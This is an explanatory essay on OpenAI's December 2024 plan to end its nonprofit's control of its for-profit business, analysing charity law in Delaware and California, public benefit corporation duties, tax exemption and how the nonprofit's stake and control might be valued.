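# OpenAI's December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control, and whether charity law allowed it

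## What OpenAI proposed in December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed to end a charity's control of its business. The for-profit subsidiary that ran the business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. The charity would hold shares in the PBC and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

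OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit charity that took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its plan left the attorneys general of Delaware and California to consider whether a charity with its purpose could give up control of the business it had built. OpenAI dropped the proposal to give up control in May 2025, and no court ruled on the question.

### The nonprofit and its purpose

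OpenAI began as a research laboratory with no products. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015. The nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, and the nonprofit would seek to open-source it "when applicable". Another clause "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to these purposes and barred any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations reproduced these clauses in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asked California's attorney general to step in.

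In 2020 the nonprofit rewrote its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and removed its commitment to open source. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI means AI that can act largely on its own and do most work of economic value better than people can.

An aim like this, written into a charity's founding documents, is its charitable purpose, and the charity's assets have to serve it. The purpose is narrower than doing good in general, so a charity set up to run a hospital cannot simply decide to spend its endowment on an opera house. Lawyers call the duty to use assets for a charitable purpose a charitable trust. The duty can come from the founding documents or from the terms of a particular gift, and OpenAI's opponents relied on both. The petitioners argued that the nonprofit held everything it owned in trust, and Musk sued over his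 own donations. OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims against Musk that he had pledged $1 billion. Cash donations from all sources came to $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk.

The named beneficiaries of a private trust can go to court if a trustee misuses the money. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or a large and shifting part of it, so under state law an official represents them. In Delaware that official is the attorney general. According to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathleen Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan, because the press had already reported that a restructuring was coming. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

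### The for-profit of 2019

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. They estimated that building AGI would cost roughly $10 billion. In *OpenAI LP* (2019), OpenAI announced a subsidiary that could take investors' money, which it called a "capped-profit" company.

OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the investment. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so $1 million could return at most $100 million. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor and expected them to be lower; Altman spoke of "single digits" in 2021, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, a right called the residual interest. It would be worth little if the company did moderately well and an enormous amount if it built AGI. OpenAI wrote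 that if it did build AGI, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. The nonprofit also received its own capped stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it moved into the subsidiary, as the company's lawyers explained in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

Nonprofit control was separate from these claims on profit. It was the legal power of the nonprofit's board to direct the for-profit, held through a wholly owned company, OpenAI GP LLC, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the for-profit's duty to the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a financial interest in the for-profit, and those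 who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The board used its power in November 2023 to remove Altman as chief executive, but reinstated him after virtually all of OpenAI's employees backed him.

Microsoft, the main corporate investor, had licences to OpenAI's technology that did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Former employees, law professors and other opponents of the restructuring reminded the attorneys general of that testimony in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025).

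### The December 27 post

OpenAI (2024) published the plan under the title *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. It said its board was "evaluating" the company's structure in consultation with outside legal and financial advisers, and did not announce a vote. But it also referred to "our plan", and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, took the announcement as a sign that the board was ready to go ahead.

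The board had three objectives. The first was to choose the structure "best for the long-term success of the mission", for which it proposed a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The second was to make the nonprofit sustainable by converting its interest in the for-profit into PBC shares, at a fair valuation set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI predicted that this would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The third was to "equip each arm to do its part". The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff for charitable projects. This division of labor was OpenAI's most explicit statement that nonprofit control would end.

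OpenAI argued mainly that it needed far more money than it had expected. It had once thought $10 billion would be enough, but now pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI. To show how quickly this need had grown, its lawyers later said that GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Investors willing to supply money on this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares instead of individually negotiated, capped interests. OpenAI also objected that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

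The cost of computing and the demand for ordinary shares are good reasons to drop the profit caps but weaker reasons to end nonprofit control. A company can issue ordinary shares and still let a charity appoint its directors, as OpenAI has done since October 2025. OpenAI did maintain at the time that control itself was an obstacle to raising money, according to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, an April 2025 Reuters story carried by Fidelity. But the only argument in the post that bears directly on control is the one about investors' interests. *Not For Private Gain* replied that the nonprofit's board could already consider those interests when doing so advanced the charitable purpose, but could not favor investors at that purpose's expense.

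### What investors had been promised

OpenAI also faced a deadline. On October 2, 2024, it announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. Investors could ask for their money back if the company did not complete its shift to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The New York Times, which the petitioners quoted, also reported a two-year deadline but said the funding would turn into debt if OpenAI missed it. The money came as convertible notes, loans that would become shares only if OpenAI became a for-profit and removed the limits on investors' returns, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI secures $6.6 billion in funding from Microsoft, Nvidia*. The reports are compatible, since a note that never converts remains a debt.

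OpenAI's own description was narrower. In a passage that Not For Private Gain quoted, it wrote that investors had insisted on terms allowing "redemption of invested funds with interest" if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". That last phrase clearly covers the caps, but whether it also covers nonprofit control depends on contracts that OpenAI has not published.

OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion for 2024, according to CSET's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion but departures point to difficult transition*. Repaying the sum at risk, nearly twice that revenue, would have been painful. A later $40 billion round came with a tighter deadline, requiring OpenAI to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the full amount.

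### Who would have held what

The table compares the 2019 structure with the December plan. Where OpenAI did not address a point, the last column shows what would normally follow from the structure it proposed.

| | Under the 2019 structure | Under the December plan |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | The for-profit, under the direction of the nonprofit's board | The PBC |
| Board power | The nonprofit's board governs the for-profit | The PBC's own board; OpenAI did not say who would elect it |
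| Profits above the caps | The nonprofit | OpenAI did not say; with ordinary shares, all shareholders in proportion to their holdings |
| AGI technology | The nonprofit's board governs it; Microsoft's licences exclude it | OpenAI did not say; by default, the PBC |

The plan left out important details. OpenAI said the nonprofit would have a "significant interest" in the business but gave no percentage or dollar figure, and it mentioned the profit caps only as part of its history. On the day of the announcement, Hays (2024) wrote in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* that the limits on returns and the special treatment of AGI were both likely to change. OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that it would remove the caps.

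OpenAI also did not specify the nonprofit's voting rights. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) interprets the plan as leaving the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder. That is the natural reading of a proposal in which the PBC would "run and control" the business, although OpenAI did not rule out giving the nonprofit a special class of shares with extra votes. The company also did not say whether most of the PBC's directors would be independent, or whether the PBC would keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. It also left open whether Altman would receive shares. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, had said in October that the directors had discussed the idea but no specific figures, according to Beaty's *OpenAI may have exceeded the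 limits of its split corporate structure* (2024).

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan within a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that he wanted to know how OpenAI would divide voting rights among the different parties. He also worried that having a rich nonprofit do good works separately would give the PBC more room to become a "normal company". In his view, the original mission had to govern the PBC's product decisions, including those on pricing and safety. Because this concern was not about money, a larger shareholding for the nonprofit would not have addressed it.

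### The dispute over "conversion"

Many people called the plan a conversion of OpenAI from a nonprofit into a for-profit. Musk's lawyers asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to block "the conversion of OpenAI, Inc. to a for-profit enterprise", according to the court's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Delaware's attorney general similarly said she had begun her review after news that OpenAI planned to convert the nonprofit itself into a PBC.

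In tax law, "conversion" usually means that a tax-exempt organization becomes a for-profit, which generally has to pay the fair market value of the old organization's assets to another charity, as Beaty explained. The December plan did not involve a conversion in this sense, because the nonprofit would have remained a charity, with its own staff and a large block of shares, and the subsidiary was already a for-profit. The plan would have changed the subsidiary's legal form and, much more importantly, who controlled it.

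OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that it was "just not true" that the nonprofit was contemplating a conversion. By then the company had decided to keep nonprofit control, so they were defending a milder plan than the one OpenAI had published in December 2024. They had a practical reason to deny a conversion, because the petitioners wanted OpenAI to fund an independent foundation with the full value of its charitable assets, as California regulators had required of nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The lawyers also argued that the regulators in those cases had relied on statutes specific to health facilities.

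The point about the statutes holds for either version of OpenAI's plan. The facts of the December version, though, look much like those of the health cases. A charity would have given up control of a business and been left with a great deal of money and other work to do. In October 2024, some of the nonprofit tax experts Beaty consulted argued that OpenAI would owe the nonprofit fair market value for any assets it transferred, even if the nonprofit continued to exist. They also asked what giving up control was worth.

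## Whether the charity could give up control and keep to its purpose

An attorney general had to decide whether giving up control of the business was consistent with the nonprofit's charitable purpose before anyone could put a price on that control.

### What the purpose covers

Since 2020 the nonprofit's purpose has been to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity, including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". The nonprofit may also support efforts to distribute the technology and its benefits safely. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of the UCLA School of Law give this fuller wording in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025).

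Building AGI is one way to pursue this aim, and the two can conflict. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted to the attorneys general a 2019 remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Under its Charter, OpenAI considers its mission fulfilled if its work helps others bring about a good outcome. It also promises to assist a careful rival that gets close to AGI first, which a charity could hardly do if its purpose were to build AGI.

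Ordinary charity can also fall outside the nonprofit's purpose. A malaria clinic, for example, helps people without affecting how AGI turns out. Free AI tutoring for poor schools fits better, because the nonprofit may distribute the technology's benefits.

### Delaware's rule for charity directors

The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the plan's opponents relied mainly on the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The F.M. Kirby Foundation, a family charity, kept 80% of its assets in shares of Alleghany Corporation, which a family member ran. Tax law gave the foundation strong reasons to sell most of them. In 1985 it swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, so Delaware's attorney general challenged the deal as unfair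 to the charity, but he lost.

He had asked the court to judge the directors as strictly as trustees. Trust law nearly prohibits trustees from self-dealing, or doing business with the trust for personal gain. The court refused, because the founder of a charitable corporation has chosen "the far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law". Under those principles, judges do not second-guess a charity's decision that is valid on its face, any more than they would a business decision. Directors with a conflict of interest must prove that a deal was entirely fair, unless independent directors approved it.

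The court then added a limit that ordinary companies do not face. People who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals" and protect its assets. An action that creates a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's aims is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if independent directors approve it. The judges said they would examine such an approval more closely than they would at a business, although the attorney general would then carry the burden of proof.

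OpenAI's board could therefore claim considerable deference if directors with no personal stake made the decision. In its April counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) stressed the "extensive deliberation" of a "well-qualified board" and listed the credentials of nine directors besides Altman. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to find out which directors had conflicts and whether any would receive shares. But even a board with no conflicts would lose if giving up control clearly threatened the charity's purpose.

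The court in Kirby observed that the foundation's business was to hold securities and give away the profits, and that exchanging one portfolio for another did not substantially affect that. The court was deciding whether the foundation's members should have voted on the swap, so the case is only an analogy for OpenAI's plan, and it does not help OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit would have exchanged the power to direct an AI laboratory for a block of shares, and its main work would have changed from governing AGI to charitable projects. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, the Kirby foundation could also support almost any charitable cause.

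### What the PBC's directors would have owed

Under the 2019 structure, the charitable purpose came before profit. The agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an investment vehicle for the for-profit, contained a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to make one.

A PBC's directors have a looser duty. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance interests but doesn't say how much weight to give each, and they owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

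Few people can enforce even this, because Section 367 allows a suit over the balance only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, 2% was worth about $3.1 billion. If a company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but it does not have to publish the report.

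Suppose OpenAI has a new model that would earn billions of dollars, but the board concludes from tests that it would make large-scale fraud much easier. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board can order the for-profit to hold the model back, and has a duty to do so if it believes a release would do humanity more harm than good. Investors have no legal claim over the lost profit. If the directors release the model anyway for the money, the attorney general can sue them.

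Under the December plan, the PBC's directors could also have held the model back, and section 365 would have protected them from shareholders who objected. But it would have protected them almost as well if they had released it. As long as they had studied the risk, had no personal conflict and reached a conclusion a sensible person could share, a judge would probably have let the decision stand. Victims of the fraud could not have sued over how the directors balanced competing interests, and the attorney general's power over charities would not have extended to the PBC's board.

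Not For Private Gain warned that only shareholders with a financial reason to favor profit would be able to sue. That overlooks the nonprofit, which would have been a large shareholder and could have sued on behalf of the mission, though with little chance of winning under such a deferential standard. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that no shareholder had enforced a PBC's public benefit in any reported case since Delaware passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier.

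These are default rules, and a company can write stricter ones into its certificate. The terms that the California Attorney General (2025) obtained in October 2025 require the PBC's board to consider only the mission when it decides safety and security issues. OpenAI had offered nothing like this in December 2024. In 2019, Brockman said OpenAI had not chosen the PBC form because it needed to "custom-write rules", including a duty to the Charter and full control by the nonprofit.

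### Whether money could replace control

The April 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain was the fullest public case against the plan. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and about a dozen former OpenAI employees. They listed six safeguards in the existing structure:

- Profit came second to the charitable purpose.
- The leadership had a duty to advance that purpose, which the attorneys general could enforce.
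- Investors' profits had a cap, and the nonprofit owned the rest.
- A majority of the board was independent.
- AGI would belong to the nonprofit.
- OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, and would assist it.

The signatories were certain only that the plan would end the first two safeguards. They expected the nonprofit to lose its rights to AGI by default, and they cited press reports that the plan would remove the profit caps. OpenAI had not disclosed enough for them to judge the remaining two. But the first two matter most, because without an enforceable duty to the mission, a board can drop the other safeguards when they become expensive.

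The letter's signatories argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. They accepted that money can in principle buy influence over AGI, but said it could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They compared the plan to a nonprofit responsible for developing nuclear technology safely selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. They also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case about a charitable trust that wanted to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. By their account, the court found that even a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to direct a company, would be inadequate. Courts in Delaware and California do not have to follow that decision.

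The Manhattan Project comparison exaggerates OpenAI's position, because the United States had only one atomic bomb program in 1943, while OpenAI had several strong American rivals in 2024. OpenAI made a similar point in May 2025, saying that its capped-profit structure had suited a world with one dominant AGI effort but not one "of many great AGI companies". A charity that controls one of several laboratories has less influence over how AGI turns out than a charity that controls the only one. The comparison is stronger as a criticism of what the nonprofit would do next, since hospitals and schools would be a strange use for the proceeds of selling either the Manhattan Project or control of OpenAI.

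Chan Loui and Horwitz also opposed the plan, but they would have accepted the nonprofit giving up control on three conditions. The nonprofit would have to receive fair market value, including compensation for the loss of control. Most of its directors would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. And its new work should include monitoring and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI. A well-funded, independent watchdog would have largely answered the Manhattan Project objection, because its money would still have served the original purpose. The December plan promised a fair valuation of the nonprofit's existing interest, but it did not mention payment for control, an independent board or a monitoring role.

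### OpenAI's case for giving up control

OpenAI's best argument was that control of a laboratory that has fallen behind is worth little to humanity. OpenAI had written in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge" to be effective at addressing AGI's effects on society. Staying there kept getting more expensive. In its counterclaims, OpenAI said that GPT-4 took 67 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3 had three years earlier. All of OpenAI's significant competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and employees. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them such shares. OpenAI concluded that blocking the restructuring would benefit companies that did not share its mission.

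A board could reasonably accept much of this, but OpenAI could have issued ordinary shares without ending nonprofit control. Its lawyers in effect conceded this five months after the December post, when they told California's attorney general that a PBC under the nonprofit's control would give investors a "recognizable capital structure" and help OpenAI attract money and talent. Courts do not usually judge directors' decisions by what the directors learned later, but an attorney general could have asked in December 2024 whether the board had studied keeping the nonprofit in control of a PBC.

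Not For Private Gain disputed a different assumption, that humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its competitors. The signatories pointed to reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and had failed to give a safety team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. In their view, the main reason to prefer OpenAI was its legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. The reported conduct took place while the nonprofit was in control, however, so it also weakens the case for keeping that control. The signatories acknowledged this in a note and answered that if OpenAI had neglected its duty, the remedy was to enforce it.

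They also considered the argument that an American company must reach AGI before a Chinese one. They replied that OpenAI could serve that goal by giving its computing power, staff and technology to another American laboratory or to the government. A charity could do that if its purpose required it, but a company with ordinary shareholders would find it much harder.

OpenAI's other defense was that work in health care, education and science is a way to share AGI's benefits. In the December post, OpenAI said that since 2019 it had planned both to build safe AGI and to "share the benefits with the world". It described the mission as "a continuous objective" that did not depend on any single system. Its lawyers later gave examples, including an AI tutor built with Khan Academy, as well as $50 million in grants, computing and software access for research institutions. These projects fit the purpose,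 but the nonprofit did not have to give up control to pay for them. It had already made grants of about $10 million in 2020 and $2.6 million in its 2023 fiscal year. OpenAI said the old structure did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit", but did not explain why.

### Control and tax exemption

Control also matters in federal tax law. A charity keeps its exemption only if it operates exclusively for exempt purposes, which is hard to show when it shares a business with a commercial partner. In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999), the United States Tax Court considered a nonprofit whose only activity was its part in a partnership that ran a surgery center. The court held that the nonprofit had "ceded effective control" to private parties and did not qualify for exemption. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in 2001.

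The Fifth Circuit's *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003) concerned a Texas hospital charity in partnership with HCA, the country's largest hospital chain. A lower court had ruled for the charity without a trial. According to Magin, in *Healthcare nonprofit's effective control over partnership will determine exempt status*, the appeals court set that judgment aside because a nonprofit must keep effective control of such a partnership. The Austin Chronicle's *Naked City* (2003) reported that the judges also questioned whether St. David's could dissolve the partnership. They sent the case back for trial without revoking the charity's tax exemption.

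OpenAI relied on the same principle in May 2025, when its lawyers wrote that a nonprofit may work through a for-profit business "while retaining control over the charitable mission". They gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. By then OpenAI had decided to keep nonprofit control. The argument would not have worked for the December plan, which would have ended that control.

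But the nonprofit would not necessarily have lost its tax exemption under that plan. Tax law generally attributes a partnership's activities to its partners, but it treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders. A charity can therefore own shares in a company it does not control. With a PBC, the exemption would have depended more on the nonprofit's own programs and on whether it had given investors too good a deal. As California's attorney general pointed out in April 2025, the Internal Revenue Service would have had to decide whether the nonprofit kept its exemption.

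### A change of purpose or only of means

Chan Loui and Horwitz saw the plan as an attempt to abandon the nonprofit's purpose, a step that usually requires a court's approval. Under the doctrine of cy pres, a judge decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the charity may adopt a new purpose, but only one as close as possible to the old one.

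OpenAI would have struggled to pass this test. Trying to make AGI benefit humanity is neither illegal nor impossible. A purpose becomes wasteful when a charity has more money than the work needs, and OpenAI said it had too little. The remaining ground is impracticability, which courts rarely find. Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that investors' dislike of the nonprofit's constraints would be enough to establish it, and they thought the proposed work in health care, education and science was too remote from the original aim.

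Which state's law governed would have affected how strictly a court applied the test. The petitioners raised that question, and OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue it. California law is strict. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's Supreme Court said that charities must use contributions "only for the purposes for which they were received in trust". In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a nonprofit had leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics. A California appeals court held that it could not abandon the hospital for the clinics, however desirable they were. Delaware law is probably more flexible. Cy pres developed in trust law, and in *Oberly* the Delaware Supreme Court treated a gift to a charitable corporation as an outright gift for its corporate purposes. Directors would still owe a special duty to those purposes.

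In the Queen of Angels case, as in the December plan, a charity was to hand its main operation to someone else and spend the income on related good works. But that charity existed to run a hospital, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit exists to secure an outcome. It may do so by "conducting and/or funding" research, so its purpose does not require it to run a laboratory. OpenAI also announced no amendment to the purpose, so on paper the plan changed only the means of pursuing it. OpenAI said in its counterclaims that the nonprofit would keep pursuing the AGI mission and that the PBC would serve "the exact same mission".

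Whether the nonprofit could give up control and keep to its purpose would have depended on its grants. Grants for AI tutors or AI-designed drugs could have counted as distributing the technology's benefits, but grants for ordinary clinics and scholarships would have abandoned the purpose without amending it, and the nonprofit would have needed a court's permission to make them. The December post did not commit the nonprofit to either kind of grant.

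Even a change of means is unlawful in Delaware if it poses a palpable threat to the charity's goals. An attorney general would have had a good argument that the published plan posed such a threat, because it would have moved decisions about AGI to directors with no duty to put humanity first and given the nonprofit no role in overseeing them. OpenAI could have answered that falling behind competitors in raising capital was the greater threat, but it would have had to show why it could not raise the money with the nonprofit still in control.

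## Whether the nonprofit would have been paid for what it gave up

*Not For Private Gain* argued that no sum could replace nonprofit control, in which case the price would hardly matter. If the nonprofit could lawfully sell control, however, an attorney general also had to ask whether it would receive a fair price and whether anyone had bargained for one on its behalf.

### What the nonprofit had to sell

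The nonprofit held a capped interest in the for-profit, the residual interest in profits above the caps, and control.

The December post promised payment for the two interests but not for control. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chair, had used similarly narrow wording in October, when he promised the nonprofit "full value for its current stake in the OpenAI for-profit" in a statement that appeared in Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024).

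The nonprofit's lawyers may have asked for more in private. Chan Loui told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in late 2024 that, as she understood it, they agreed the nonprofit should receive a control premium. She and Wiblin mentioned premiums of 20% to 40%. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October, so a premium in that range would be $31 billion to $63 billion. Wiblin thought bidders might pay a far larger premium for OpenAI than for a furniture company.

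The residual interest is harder to value, partly because outsiders do not know where it begins. Chan Loui assumed that Microsoft could earn 100 times its investment, or $1 trillion on $10 billion, before the nonprofit received anything above the caps. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* put Microsoft's cap at "apparently $92 billion", with the nonprofit entitled to 2% of profits until Microsoft reached it. Lower caps would make the residual interest pay out sooner and be worth more. Even with high caps, it was probably worth something. Chan Loui pointed out that new investors were insisting on removing the caps, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought profits would never reach them.

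### A worked example

The residual interest can make up most of the price even if it will probably pay nothing. The inputs here are invented, and all amounts are in billions of dollars. Suppose the capped interest is worth 30, and OpenAI has a 2% chance of earning 8,000 above the caps and otherwise earns nothing above them. The residual interest then has an expected value of 160. Suppose also that the whole company is worth 300 and that control adds a premium of 20%, or 60. The last column changes only the chance of earning the 8,000.

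| Invented figures, $ billion | 2% chance | 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Capped interest | 30 | 30 |
| Residual interest | 160 | 16 |
| Control premium | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 250 | 106 |

Lowering the estimated chance of an unprecedented fortune from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 takes $144 billion off the total, whereas doubling the control premium to 40% would add only $60 billion. An appraiser can't tell from a company's accounts which of those odds is right, so two honest appraisers could disagree by more than $100 billion.

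The totals also include no discount for delay. If the 8,000 arrived in 15 years and buyers wanted a return of 10% a year, the 160 would be worth about 38 today. The parts may also overlap, because investors who expect uncapped shares are already paying for the chance of very large profits, so a premium on the 300 counts some of the residual interest twice. Control also directly affected the claims on profit, because the board had the power to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI.

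Wiblin gave a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance of $100 trillion makes the nonprofit's interest worth $1 trillion. That was more than six times what investors had valued the entire company at, even though they were buying notes that would convert into shares with uncapped returns. The nonprofit could have argued that the investors were too pessimistic, and it could have refused to sell at their price, but it could not have made them pay more than they thought its interest was worth.

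Investors would pay more for an OpenAI free of nonprofit control than for one under it. Wiblin asked which value should set the nonprofit's payment, and favored the higher one. An independent owner would probably have demanded at least part of the difference, since the gain depended on its consent. Chan Loui noted the counterargument that the nonprofit needed the new investment to pursue its purpose, which gave it a reason to settle for less.

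### The estimates and Musk's bid

In late 2024, Chan Loui had heard estimates of between $37 billion and $80 billion for the nonprofit's payment. The low figure was for its interest in OpenAI's intellectual property, and the high one was roughly half of the company's $157 billion valuation. A January 2025 Financial Times story, carried by the NZ Herald, put the nonprofit's likely stake at tens of billions of dollars. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the nonprofit's powers over the business could themselves be worth billions.

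Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, had suggested a figure of at least $30 billion shortly before the October 2024 funding round. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports this as his estimate for control alone. But he used the same figure for all of the nonprofit's assets in Public Citizen's letter to the two attorneys general, *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*.

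In January 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, urged the attorneys general to let outside investors bid for the nonprofit's stake, arguing that only an auction could ensure that it received the most money. When Wiblin raised this approach as a thought experiment, Chan Loui saw a difficulty. Under OpenAI's plan, ownership might be spread so widely that nobody would gain control, and then no single buyer would be paying for it. The nonprofit would still have lost control, so this is a reason to doubt the size of the control premium but not to leave it out.

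In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, about a third of OpenAI's reported valuation of $300 billion at the time. Altman rejected the offer immediately. The petitioners nevertheless asked California's attorney general to treat the offer amount as the minimum value of the charitable assets.

OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's bid "a sham bid by a financially motivated competitor". Musk owned xAI, a rival that had raised more than $12 billion, and the lawyers cited a report that he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. They also quoted press descriptions of the bid as a "spoiler" meant to disrupt OpenAI's fundraising. Finally, they argued that the bid was irrelevant once the nonprofit was going to keep control.

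Musk's willingness to withdraw his offer is good evidence that he wanted to stop the plan, but it does not show that he lacked the money or that the price was too high. The offer is still poor evidence of what anyone else would have paid, because a competitor might pay extra to weaken a rival. The nonprofit's directors could also have rejected a high bid from a buyer they believed would endanger its purpose. But the lawyers' point about control applied only to the revised plan of May 2025. Under the December plan, the nonprofit was giving up control, and a board that accepted less than $97.4 billion would have had to explain why.

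### Who would have bargained for the nonprofit

A fair price is normally one that unrelated parties would agree to in an arm's-length deal, with each looking after its own interests. OpenAI had trouble meeting this standard because Altman was on both sides. He ran the business and sat on the nonprofit's board. He signed the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, *Form 990* (2025), as its director, president and chief executive. Public Citizen cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was considering giving him a 7% stake, worth about $10 billion. Altman reportedly denied this to staff.

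Investors and employees also stood to gain from a low price, since they would get any shares the nonprofit did not receive. The nonprofit, whose directors were part-time, was badly equipped to resist. Chan Loui said it had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, and its employees had moved to the for-profit.

She thought the board could still reach a valid decision if it left the matter to directors with no financial interest in the for-profit. Altman could present his case but would have to stay out of their discussion and the vote. She believed the newer directors had no conflicts. She knew the nonprofit had its own lawyers but did not know whether it had its own valuation experts. She thought the investment bank advising OpenAI represented the organization as a whole.

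Public Citizen considered the conflict impossible to cure. Most of the directors had joined after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and Public Citizen argued that they were too close to him for his absence from the talks to matter. It inferred their loyalties from how they had joined and from OpenAI's record on safety. This circumstantial evidence did not prove that any particular director was biased, but it gave an attorney general good reason to examine how the directors negotiated.

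OpenAI risked having to return $6.6 billion to investors if it failed to restructure within two years, an arrangement Wiblin likened to the investors holding a gun to the head of the business. A truly separate owner could have used that deadline to charge a great deal for its consent, but the nonprofit controlled the company that had accepted the deadline. Public Citizen concluded that the nonprofit must have agreed to the terms, and so had given up its bargaining power before the negotiations began.

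OpenAI's main safeguard was to have independent financial advisers set the valuation. Advisers can compare OpenAI with similar companies, test its managers' forecasts and warn directors that an offer is too low. But they value only what the client asks them to, so a bank hired to value the nonprofit's "interest in the existing for-profit" could do that job perfectly and still leave out the value of the nonprofit's control. Public Citizen thought that OpenAI's conflicts would taint any outside adjudicator it employed. That objection seems too strong if directors without conflicts choose the adviser and its fee does not depend on the deal going through.

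An appraiser who answered to the regulator would have been safer than one who answered to OpenAI. In May 2025, Delaware's attorney general was planning to hire an investment bank for her own valuation of OpenAI's assets, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). But her bank, too, would have had to guess the chance of enormous profits.

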